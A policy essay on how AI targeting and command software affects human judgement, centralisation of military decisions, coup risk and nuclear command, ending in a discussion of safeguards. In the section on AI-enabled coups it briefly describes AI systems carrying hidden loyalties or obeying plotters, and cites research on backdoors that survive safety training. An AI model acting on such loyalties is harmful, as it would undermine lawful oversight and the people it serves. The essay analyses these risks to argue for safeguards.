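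### When software improves human judgement

The US government argued in 2018 that automated targeting functions can help weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. People also make terrible mistakes without a machine's recommendation. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the team watched an aid worker's car for hours. An Air Force review attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias. The team expected an attacker and interpreted what it saw accordingly.

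Experiments support the argument under some conditions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. People and AI together tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI. Soldiers met that condition in the 2024 comparison, where they recognised tanks more reliably than Maven. If Maven's models have since overtaken them, a reviewer who overrules the software could add errors. She would then contribute most by checking information the model lacks, such as a recent report that a family has moved into the building.

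The danger of automation bias also depends on what the software recommends. If it lists reasons not to strike, an officer who trusts a false warning misses a valid target instead of killing civilians. In Kabul, a program that listed innocent explanations for the driver's movements might have helped. Palantir's tool for rechecking old intelligence is of this kind. But officers may treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is valid, so they need to know which problems the tool can't detect.

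Hepworth and colleagues would put less weight on having a human approve each action. They propose "meaningful human command", in which commanders set the intent and limits for machines, somewhat as they do for subordinates under mission command. This suits situations that move too fast for someone to approve each action, and commanders can think about the limits before the fighting starts. But limits also depend on good data. A ban on striking schools would not have protected the school at Minab while the target list still described it as a military building.

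Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong, or they can't know how far to trust the software. The Pentagon has become worse at telling them. In May 2026, Military Times reports, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. An officer who approved a strike on the wrong building may never learn of the mistake, and so would have no reason to check the next recommendation more carefully.

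## How a shared battlefield picture moves decisions up to one commander

When an officer approves strikes from a screen, a general on another continent may be watching the same screen. A senior commander who sees what the unit sees, can call it directly and will answer for the result has good reasons to make the decision himself, even though the software does not require him to.

### Why senior commanders step in

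*Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star American general who watched video from a Predator drone for two hours. He saw two insurgent leaders slip into a compound and other men come and go with weapons, and he ordered a strike. According to Brookings' *The Rise of the Tactical General*, he also chose the size of the bomb. He reasoned that any civilians inside must know that fighters were using the compound. But a small child might not have known, and the fighters might have stopped someone who did know from leaving. More video wouldn't have settled what the civilians knew or whether they could leave. The general was understandably proud of having checked for himself, but he gave the rest of his command little attention during those two hours.

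Singer doesn't name the general. A better-documented case comes from the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, which the journalist Richard Whittle reconstructed in *Predator* (2014). An armed drone had followed a convoy to a compound near Kandahar, and American officers thought the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, was in it. General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, was watching the video in Florida, while the officers running the air campaign watched it in Saudi Arabia and had jets ready to bomb the building. Franks approved a missile from the drone, whose crew sat in Virginia, and it blew up a vehicle outside. The air commanders didn't know who had given the order, and Omar, if he was there, got away.

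Franks was entitled to decide, because he outranked them. But he could reach the drone without going through the people coordinating the jets, so they could see the battlefield without knowing what he had decided. Nobody can know whether the jets' bombs would have killed Omar, but the episode shows that people can share a picture of the battlefield and still not know who is deciding what.

### From the helicopter to the network

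The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld found the same temptation in Vietnam. In *Command in War* (1985), he describes an American company commander in a firefight, with his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Each had a radio and could see the fighting. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016), a commentary rather than a history, adds that the officers on the ground strongly disliked this arrangement.

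In his history of command from ancient Greece to Vietnam, van Creveld argues that commanders always want more certainty than they have. They can try to gather and process more information, or organise the force so that each part can do its job with less. He thinks the second approach has usually worked better. At Jena, Napoleon didn't know that one of his marshals was fighting the main Prussian army several miles away, but he won anyway because his corps could fight alone. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, an Israeli general directed a counterattack by radio from a distant headquarters. He was mistaken about where his brigades were, and the attack failed.

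Nextgov (2017) goes too far in claiming that every improvement in information technology has led to more direct control. Its examples include Prussian generals who complained about constant telegrams and American soldiers who complained about the radio in the Second World War. But the Prussian army developed mission command, which loosens control, in the same decades that it adopted the telegraph.

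In 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, American advocates of "network-centric warfare", argued that better networks would loosen control by letting well-informed units coordinate with each other without waiting for orders. Milan Vego of the US Naval War College warned that senior commanders would be tempted to use the same networks to meddle. *Command Concepts* (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999) puts less weight on the network and more on the quality of the commander's ideas. It argues that a headquarters mainly needs to learn when its plan has stopped fitting events, which takes far less data than a live view of every unit.

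Vego's warning had proved fairly accurate by 2017, when General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, admitted that the Army preached mission command but didn't necessarily practise it day to day. A teacher at the Army War College told Breaking Defense (2017) about four-star generals who wanted the radio frequency of a platoon they were watching on a big screen. The same teacher had also known a commander, presumably with similar equipment, who marked out a "sandbox" and let subordinates work within it.

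### When every level has the same data

The hopeful argument is that a shared picture reduces the need to ask headquarters for permission. A battery commander often asks because headquarters knows things the battery doesn't, such as where friendly patrols are, and a shared map would show the battery those patrols.

The US Army's 4th Infantry Division is testing a command system called Next Generation Command and Control. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, an officer in the division, told Osborn (2026) that data from many sources goes into a shared layer "accessible from all Echelons", or levels of command. But in his example, the division's commanding general makes the decision using "the rawest, most up-to-date data", and information then goes back down to the tactical level. The example describes faster command, but it doesn't show that lower levels make more of the decisions. The article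 also relies partly on a supplier's marketing and has no figures for how many decisions are now made at each level.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* draws on a model by Bradford Witt and Sorin Adam Matei to offer a theoretical reason for optimism. In the model, mission command depends on managing the differences between what a superior and a subordinate know. Software that manages these differences well could give the battery more information about its neighbours. But it could also give the general more information about the valley in front of the battery, which weakens the case for delegating.

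Both effects have appeared in the war in Ukraine. With Delta, a drone crew can see a target that another unit found and attack it without a long exchange with headquarters. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* lists other jobs that such software in general must do, including keeping aircraft apart, assigning tasks and tracking whose drone is where. Crews can act alone safely when the software keeps aircraft apart, but task assignment gives power to whoever sets the priorities. Western analysts who have visited Ukrainian command posts have also described senior officers using live drone video to direct small groups of soldiers, which is what Milley complained about.

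Giving everyone the same data also creates a security risk. In September 2025 an internal US Army memo warned that an early version of the 4th Infantry Division's system let any authorised user see all its applications and data, regardless of clearance. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems. But if the Army restricts access too much in response, the battery loses the shared picture that was supposed to let it act alone.

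### Who may strike, who may override and what happens in silence

Hepworth and colleagues describe centralisation in terms of decision rights. A centralised force gives the authority to decide to a few people and a decentralised force gives it to many, though most real forces mix the two. A shared map doesn't grant anyone that authority, so the rules that assign it matter more than what the map shows.

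Suppose a battery has found a launcher, and its division headquarters can also see the launcher. Under one rule, the battery must wait for the division to approve the strike. Under another, it may fire unless the division objects within two minutes. If the division's staff are busy with something else, the battery holds its fire under the approval rule and shoots under the objection rule, even though the data and the people are the same.

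The choice matters more when an enemy jams the radio. A battery that needs approval can't fire, so the launcher escapes, while one that may fire unless someone objects will do so even if the division has just learned that a family is sheltering next to the launcher. A commander could set a rule for each kind of target, for example by letting the battery fire without approval at launchers in open country but requiring approval for any building in a town. The US Army's general instruction to act within the commander's intent when out of contact helps with cases nobody foresaw, but it works badly if officers have spent years asking permission for everything.

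In December 2016, in the middle of its campaign in Iraq, the US-led coalition changed these rules to let more officers near the front approve air strikes that had previously gone through a headquarters in Baghdad. Iraqi troops in Mosul got support faster as a result. The following March, an American bomb aimed at two snipers brought down a building there and killed more than 100 civilians. American investigators blamed explosives that Islamic State had stored inside, and found that the officers involved didn't know civilians were in the building. A general in Baghdad might not have known either, because bad weather had kept drones from watching the area. The case is therefore weak evidence against delegation, but it shows that officers near the fight can also be wrong about who is inside a building.

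If an approval step is a software setting in the command system, a headquarters can add it to every battery's screen in an afternoon. Mission command would remain the official doctrine, and outsiders would have no way of noticing the change. Armed forces should log these settings and every case in which a senior officer overrides a junior one.

### Five sectors, one mistake

Central control also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose the hostile coast has five sectors, and every morning someone must decide whether to move each sector's launchers forward or hold them back. Each decision is wrong 10% of the time.

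If five commanders decide independently, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

and the chance that all five are wrong is

0.1⁵ = 0.001%

or about one day in 270 years. If one commander instead makes a single decision and applies it everywhere, all five sectors are right on 90% of days and all five are wrong on the other 10%. The expected number of wrong sectors is 0.5 a day in both cases (5 × 0.1), so central control has not reduced the number of errors. It has concentrated them on fewer days.

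Which pattern is better depends on how much harm the errors do. If a single mistake could be a disaster, such as sinking a neutral ship and bringing its country into the war, the central commander's 10% chance of error is much better than the independent commanders' 41% chance of at least one. If the force can absorb a mistake in one sector but not in five, independent commanders are far safer. Suppose each wrong sector does one unit of harm, but five at once do 100 because no neighbour is left to cover the gap. The independent commanders' errors then do about 0.5 units of harm a day on average, and the central commander's do ten. To match that, the central commander would have to be wrong only 0.5% of the time. A better picture at headquarters might well reduce 10% to 5%, but a reduction to 0.5% is much less likely.

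Now give the five commanders the same planning model, which is also wrong 10% of the time. On half of the days all five follow its recommendation, and on the other half they decide independently. The chance that all five are wrong becomes

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 5%

or one day in 20. Each commander still has full authority over her own sector, but the force has lost half the protection it would get from not centralising at all.

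The chance of total failure depends on whether the commanders follow the model on the same days. If each commander separately follows it half the time, then on a day when the model is wrong, each has a 55% chance of being wrong (50% from following the model and 5% from her own mistakes). The chance of total failure is then 0.1 × 0.55⁵, or about 0.5%. This is a tenth of the previous figure, but still about 500 times the figure for independent commanders.

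| Who decides | At least one sector wrong | All five wrong | Expected wrong sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent commanders | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Each follows a shared model half the time, separately | 30% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| All follow a shared model on the same half of days | 25% | 5% | 0.5 |
| One commander, one decision for all | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

In a real war the 5% figure is probably the better guide, because commanders are likely to rely on the software most during heavy fighting, which often reaches all the sectors at once. Commanders can also share errors without a planning model. If the common database labels a school as a barracks, as the one used for the Minab strike did, five careful officers will see the same wrong label. To make their decisions more independent, they need some evidence from outside the shared system, such as reports from their own scouts.

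The example is simpler than a real campaign. A central commander can give each sector a different order, which makes total failure less likely. Some operations, such as an attack that must begin everywhere at the same minute, need one decision. Local commanders are also never fully independent, since they went to the same schools and read the same intelligence. But the effect should still run in the same direction, and the Pentagon is building tools that many headquarters will share. Its AI office is developing Agent Network, the AI battle-management project, with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. If all of them use the same agents, a flaw that staff first notice in one region may already be affecting the others.

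### Jamming, cyberattack and the loss of a headquarters

A headquarters can fail by chance or because an enemy attacks it. Suppose any headquarters has a 5% chance of being out of action on a given day. With one headquarters for the whole coast, all five sectors lose their commander on 5% of days. With five separate headquarters, all five sectors would almost never lose their commanders on the same day. Adding a reserve ready to take over from the single headquarters reduces the 5% to 0.25%, provided the two fail independently. A missile that hits one building may leave the reserve untouched, but a flaw in software they both run could disable both.

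Shared communications create a similar weakness even without a central commander. On 24 July 2025, a fault in the Starlink satellite network cut service for about two and a half hours, and the head of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the entire front. The brigades had their own commanders and drones but relied on one company's satellites. A planned attack could probably do more damage than this fault did, because an attacker would choose the worst moment.

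A cyberattack that quietly moves symbols on the map can do more harm than jamming, because a unit with a frozen map or a dead radio knows to use its fallback rules. If an intruder shifts the recorded positions of friendly patrols by two kilometres in a shared database, every battery may avoid the false positions and treat the real ones as safe to shell. Scale AI's paper *Agentic Warfare* recommends exercises that include jamming, false signals, cyberattack, deception and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from or uses). The company sells AI to the military, but this advice is sensible. The exercises should also remove the main headquarters without warning and record how long each sector takes to start making its own decisions.

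### Chinese command doctrine

Chinese doctrine already gives the centre more authority. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and in most of its larger units a commander shares authority with a political commissar while a Party committee takes the important decisions. *Why a Political Sensibility Is Important to Successful Military Command*, a contribution to a discussion of a book on command, notes that autocrats sometimes control their officers tightly to prevent a coup. A ruler who fears a coup may value a live view of every unit even if it does not help win battles.

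Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who specialises in China, asked in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) whether this system is too rigid for mission command. He found Chinese interest in the idea but doubted that it fits with collective decisions and Party control. The Chinese military has also criticised its own officers in a slogan known as the "five incapables", which Dennis Blasko, a former American attaché in Beijing, documented in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). The slogan describes officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected.

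Software that proposes decisions would appeal to an army with that view of its officers. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early study of Chinese writing on military AI, Elsa Kania suggested that Chinese commanders might for this reason rely on AI more heavily than American ones. In the five-sector example, heavier reliance would move the force towards the bottom of the table. The choice could still be reasonable, since a weak local commander who is wrong 30% of the time might do better with a model that is wrong 10% of the time. China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but doesn't explain who will make the decisions in such warfare.

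In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom of the RAND Corporation found that Chinese military publications treat war as a contest between systems, in which one side wins by breaking the other's command posts, data links and sensors. An American force that depended on one headquarters or one shared data store would be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

These sources describe what Chinese officers write and teach. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so there is little evidence of how its commanders would behave with modern software. Milley's complaint suggests that American practice also differs from doctrine. The difference between the two armies may therefore be smaller than their manuals suggest, though an American officer who acts on her own judgment can at least cite doctrine to justify it.

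### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. It doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners want to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command begin work by 1 October 2027.

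Most of the evidence suggests that Autowarcom will supply drones and robots but won't direct them in battle. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes its purpose as "building and providing" these systems. Hegseth expects it to become the Pentagon's main buyer of autonomous technology (The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*). Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are leading the preparations under the name Project Agincourt, wrote in October that combatant commanders must be able to "wield" the systems in combat and that each region should build its own mix of them (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*).

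The new command may do more than buy systems, however. Mark Cancian of CSIS questioned why a combatant command should concentrate on buying, since such commands normally direct forces. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare* describes earlier internal documents in which a new command would coordinate drone, aircraft and vessel operations. The mission statement that West and Strasiser circulated in November includes both building unmanned systems and delivering "persistent combat power", which could mean either buying systems or directing forces. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up a component command under the new one. These components could manage purchases and training or control units.

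Cancian thinks it would be "a very bad idea" for the command to take over drone operations from the services, because drones have to work closely with the troops around them and their crews would then answer to someone far away. His argument seems right for a small drone scouting ahead of an infantry company. It is less clearly right for a long-range drone that crosses several regions, although an existing combatant command could usually direct that too.

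Special Operations Command is a precedent for separating the buying of equipment from the command of missions. It has its own budget and buys its own equipment, but by law the regional commander directs its missions unless the President or the Secretary of Defense decides otherwise. Hegseth has promised the new command similar "service-like authorities" (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). Congress could copy the rule about missions along with the budget powers, which would largely settle who directs the new command's missions.

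Congress might neither create the command nor give it special budget and buying powers. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the President can create the command under existing law, but the special powers may need legislation. Vincent, however, reports that creating the command itself requires a statute. The Senate committee's draft defence act includes a similar command with more limited buying powers, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the chair of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled trouble for the plan. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the Secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

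Even a command that only buys equipment can centralise some decisions. The Department of War's June 2026 memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, already allows the office that is preparing the command to set and enforce common technical standards and to direct how the services buy unmanned systems. Common standards should help drones from different makers share a map, but a common image-recognition model would spread the same errors to every region, even if each region had chosen its own aircraft.

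## What AI command systems change for a single political leader

Unlike a general who takes over a battery's decision, a president has no superior in the chain of command who can stop him. Courts and legislatures can limit how a president uses force, but they usually act slowly, so when he gives an order, most of the restraint comes from the people who have to carry it out.

### The people an order passes through

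On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Special forces needed permission to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul. A colonel at the Capital Defence Command later testified that he had held the helicopters back because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight, and they arrived about 40 minutes late. Other officers testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag lawmakers out of the building. The 190 members who reached the chamber voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon declared it.

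A program that cleared flights would have checked the route for other aircraft and approved the flight in seconds. Its designers probably wouldn't have thought to include a check on what the soldiers were going to do.

Leaders have needed planners, lawyers, officers who relay orders and soldiers who fire. Language models can already draft options and summarise reports for planners, so a small group could prepare an operation that once needed a large staff. Doing without that staff removes an early warning, because planners learn about an operation before it happens and can tell the leader that it will fail or tell somebody outside that it is illegal.

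Software can also compare a target with a list of protected sites, and a language model can write a plausible legal opinion. But unlike a military lawyer, a model can't resign or lose a licence, and users who dislike its answer can rephrase the question until it produces the one they want. Human lawyers don't always stop an operation either. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command had disagreed with the administration's view that strikes on alleged drug-smuggling boats were lawful. The strikes continued, but the public learned of the objection. A leader can also weaken this check without software, by removing the lawyers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

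Maven can already pass an approved target straight to a firing unit, which leaves no pause for someone like the colonel in Seoul to ask a question.

Software has replaced the soldiers who fire weapons less than it has replaced other military personnel. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's claim, which surfaced in June 2026, that ten drones without a communications link had found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July and apparently had no antenna. If these accounts are right, nobody could have called the drones back. But people still armed and launched them, and could have refused. The Department of War's policy on autonomous weapons requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one to follow the law of war, so fewer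 people have that duty when fewer are involved.

The number of people matters because a leader can't be sure of all of them. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

With ten people, the chance that at least one refuses falls to 40%, and with three to 14%. In practice one refusal may not stop an order, because the leader can find a replacement. People also watch each other, so one refusal can lead to others, or everyone may comply because no one else has refused. But a leader can choose three loyal people much more easily than 100.

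### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let one person or a small group seize power without the cooperation that coups have always needed. They consider military officers, the heads of AI companies, and elected leaders who use their office to escape legal limits. Their argument has roughly five premises, and today's command systems fit some much better than others.

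1. *Seizing power illegally takes many people, and enough refusals can stop it.* The events in Seoul support this, and it was true long before the software existed.
2. *AI becomes able to do those people's work.* Today's systems partly meet this premise. They find targets, draft plans and pass on orders, but there is no public case of one running a whole operation.
3. *Armed forces use AI in place of people on a scale that matters.* This is mostly not the case yet. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so it assists a large workforce and hasn't replaced it. Davidson and his co-authors don't need a fully automated army, however, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.
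4. *The AI obeys the plotters.* There is no public evidence of this in any command system. A head of state could openly demand systems that obey him alone, a developer could hide a loyalty in a model during training, or a few people could keep far better AI for themselves. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training, though they had put it there deliberately as an experiment.
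5. *Nobody else can stop the plotters in time.* This isn't true of the United States today. Its many military units, state National Guards and police forces don't all depend on one AI system.

So present systems make some steps of such a coup easier, but they don't make it possible. A single platform whose approval settings a few administrators can change would make it easier to get obedience.

AI command systems also need people to load the drones, repair the servers and retrain the models when they fail in snow. A leader who replaced his officers with these systems would depend on a smaller group of technicians, who could also refuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires that subordinates' goals fit the leader's well enough. By that standard, a president who can't inspect a model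 has to trust whoever trained it. The argument that AI lets a leader do without his subordinates' cooperation is therefore less convincing for a head of state than for the head of an AI company.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the best models. Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 is partly consistent with these proposals. It requires AI to operate within the law and defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who act "to accomplish a lawful objective". But it also requires AI to be "steerable" and does not specify how a model should handle an unlawful order. Because it forbids suppliers to keep any means of preventing use, officials could treat a refusal that a company had trained into its model as a breach. Congress could avoid this by writing the required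 refusals into law, so that suppliers would not be imposing limits of their own.

Such refusals would carry their own risks, because a model might misclassify a lawful emergency deployment as a coup, or an enemy might deliberately cause that error at a critical moment.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares AI systems that governments already had, looking for authoritarian uses: Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, British facial-recognition vans, an Amsterdam welfare-fraud model called SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, a Chinese policing platform in Xinjiang, and Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces. The paper follows each system through ten stages, from the original idea and purchase to testing, safeguards and current use, drawing on sources such as audits,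 procurement notices, leaked screenshots and news investigations. It records which features helped with any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability or repressing people before they have done anything.

The researchers had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies, but found similar features in both. Central control helped the executive because fewer officials could veto its actions. Sfera's official purpose was convenience, yet by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Scattered control also helped, because it made it hard to say who was responsible for misuse. For example, police, businesses and homeowners' associations all use Flock's cameras, which are in more than 6,000 cities. The technology didn't have to be advanced, since officials in Xinjiang used simple rules to decide whom to detain. Only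 Amsterdam formally scrapped its system, after audits found bias.

Six cases are too few to show how common any of this is, and these six differ greatly in size and purpose. Lavender is the only military one, and none is a command system like Maven. Sania and colleagues found little information about how developers had designed and tested most of them. They searched for features that help authoritarian practices and left features that restrain those practices for later work, so they can't estimate the overall effect. They found that both central and scattered control can help such practices, so an armed force can't use their results to choose between the two.

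The Moscow case is the most relevant to a political leader, because the government used an existing system against protesters. A shared map that can find launchers could also show demonstrators' movements if somebody connected the right data. The Senate's draft defence act would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Liang notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

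### Nuclear weapons

In the United States, the President alone can already order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide follows the President with a briefcase of strike options and communications equipment. The President would normally consult the Secretary of Defense and senior officers but doesn't need their consent. To give the order, the President reads a code from a card to an officer at a command centre, who sends a short coded message to the crews who operate the weapons. Land-based missiles could leave their silos within about five minutes.

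The President's launch code proves who is giving the order, but not that the order is lawful or the President is sane. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said he would tell the President if an order was illegal. To prevent an unauthorised launch, two officers in a launch centre must act together, and a second centre normally has to join them, but the crews have little chance to judge an authorised order.

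AI could affect what the President believes during those few minutes. Nuclear attacks are far rarer than launchers on a hostile coast, so even a very good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 100,000. Warning software detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is

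(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

The United States therefore looks for confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which follow missiles in flight. If the radar detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, its agreement raises the 9% chance that the attack is real to about 91%. But if one AI model interprets the data from both, it may make the same mistake twice, and the President would hear that two systems agree.

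In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. AI might help an officer like him by quickly finding a harmless explanation, such as the sunlight on clouds that had fooled the satellites. It could also give a president more time by sorting the evidence faster. Using AI to draft the president's advice is more dangerous. A ranked list of strikes with no option to wait would put the same pressure on a president as on a targeting officer, with far worse consequences.

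American rules deal much more with machines that launch weapons than with machines that advise. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but it set no penalty. President Biden's 2024 framework for AI in national security went further and required a human in the loop for actions critical to informing such a decision as well as executing it. In June 2026 Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind that framework "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework itself. The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Trump may have kept the rule in the classified annex or elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell.

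Members of both parties had sought the Senate draft's ban on AI launch decisions since 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June 2026 that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Congress had not passed the defence act by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Even if the ban becomes law, a president could follow an AI's advice exactly without violating the ban, because he would formally have made the decision.

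The same weakness affects the November 2024 statement in Lima, in which Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a useful first step between rivals, but the two leaders didn't define human control or agree on how to check it. There seems to be no public sign that either country has withdrawn from the statement or made it binding. The Straits Times reports that security experts in both countries were still calling for guardrails on military AI, including for nuclear weapons, when Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

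### The case for one final decider

Somebody has to have final authority in a war. If a president and a defence secretary could each veto the other, an attack might arrive while they argued, and units might receive conflicting orders. An enemy that expected such a dispute might also be more willing to attack.

Civilian control is another reason not to rely too much on refusal to obey orders. Officers who ignore lawful orders because they think them unwise take a decision that belongs to elected leaders. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly opposed his policy in the Korean War. Soldiers have also led many of the world's coups, so software that made a government less dependent on its generals could protect an elected leader. But this argument applies only while the leader accepts elections and courts.

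AI command systems could also make a leader easier to hold to account. Software can record which options a president saw, who objected and how long the decision took, whereas a phone call may leave no trace. Such a record would make it harder for a leader to blame a subordinate or a faulty model. Richard Nixon's tapes helped end his presidency in 1974, but only after the Supreme Court ordered him to hand them over. Leaders can also avoid the system. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed strikes on Yemen in a chat on the messaging service Signal, with some messages set to disappear.

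Sole authority can be limited to certain decisions. For example, a president could keep sole authority to respond to an attack but need someone else's consent to start a nuclear war or send armed drones into an American city.

### Safeguards against one-person control

The main safeguards deal with different abuses, and most of them cost some time.

| Safeguard | Abuse it mainly prevents | Delay | How secrecy weakens it |
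|---|---|---|---|
| Consent by two officials | An impulsive strike | Minutes, if both are reachable | Both may depend on the same secret summary |
| Legislative authorisation | A war without public consent | Hours to weeks | Members vote on evidence the executive selects |
| Independent legal review | Unlawful targets or illegal use of troops at home | Minutes to days | Outsiders can't test a secret opinion |
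| Protected logs | Destroyed evidence and false blame | Almost none | Few people may read them |
| Duty to refuse unlawful orders | Plainly criminal orders | None, unless someone refuses | A soldier who sees only coordinates can't judge the order |

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that a nuclear first strike should require the defence secretary to confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general to confirm that it is legal. This rule would probably stop a sudden, irrational order, but it would be less effective against a president who had chosen both officials for their loyalty. Giving the second official a fixed term and access to the original sensor data would help.

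Waivers could also require the consent of two officials. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revised policy that lets the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security waive even prohibitions on uses of AI. That official must consult others and document the reasons, and can't waive a law. But a limit that exists only in department policy now depends largely on one person, and the department has armed officers who operate inside the country.

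Legislatures are too slow to decide how to answer incoming missiles, but they usually have time to vote on a war of choice. Germany generally requires parliamentary consent before it sends armed forces abroad, with an exception for emergencies. In the United States, the Senate failed to pass a resolution challenging Trump's war powers in Iran, and even a successful vote may not be enough. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, a commentary, reports that the administration denies that Congress had the authority to impose the limits on its power in some recent statutes. If a vote did not restrain the president, Congress would have to rely on funding, oversight or impeachment, all of which take longer than an operation.

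Legal review is most useful when the reviewer can delay an order and the leader can't easily dismiss the reviewer. Keeping logs doesn't delay orders, so there is little reason not to do it. A copy should go to a body outside the defence department, because an administrator who can change an approval setting may also be able to delete the record of the change. But logs can't stop a coup, and a leader whose coup succeeds will probably control whoever reads them.

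The duty to refuse is the only safeguard in the table that works after every official at the top has agreed to an abuse. It is hard to use because American military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks punishment if a court finds it lawful. When six Democratic lawmakers reminded troops in November 2025 that they could refuse illegal orders, Trump called it seditious behaviour. War on the Rocks reports that Hegseth also plans to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20%. That would leave fewer senior officers in a position to object.

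The duty to refuse remains when software takes over military tasks, but there may be nobody left in a position to carry it out. Armed forces could prevent this by keeping people in some steps that software could do, such as clearing flights over the capital or loading weapons for use at home, and by telling them what the mission is. In the invented example, adding 20 people to an operation that needs only three would raise the chance of at least one refusal from 14% to 69%. Involving more people would be too slow for shooting down a missile, but an order to send troops into the country's own parliament can wait an hour.
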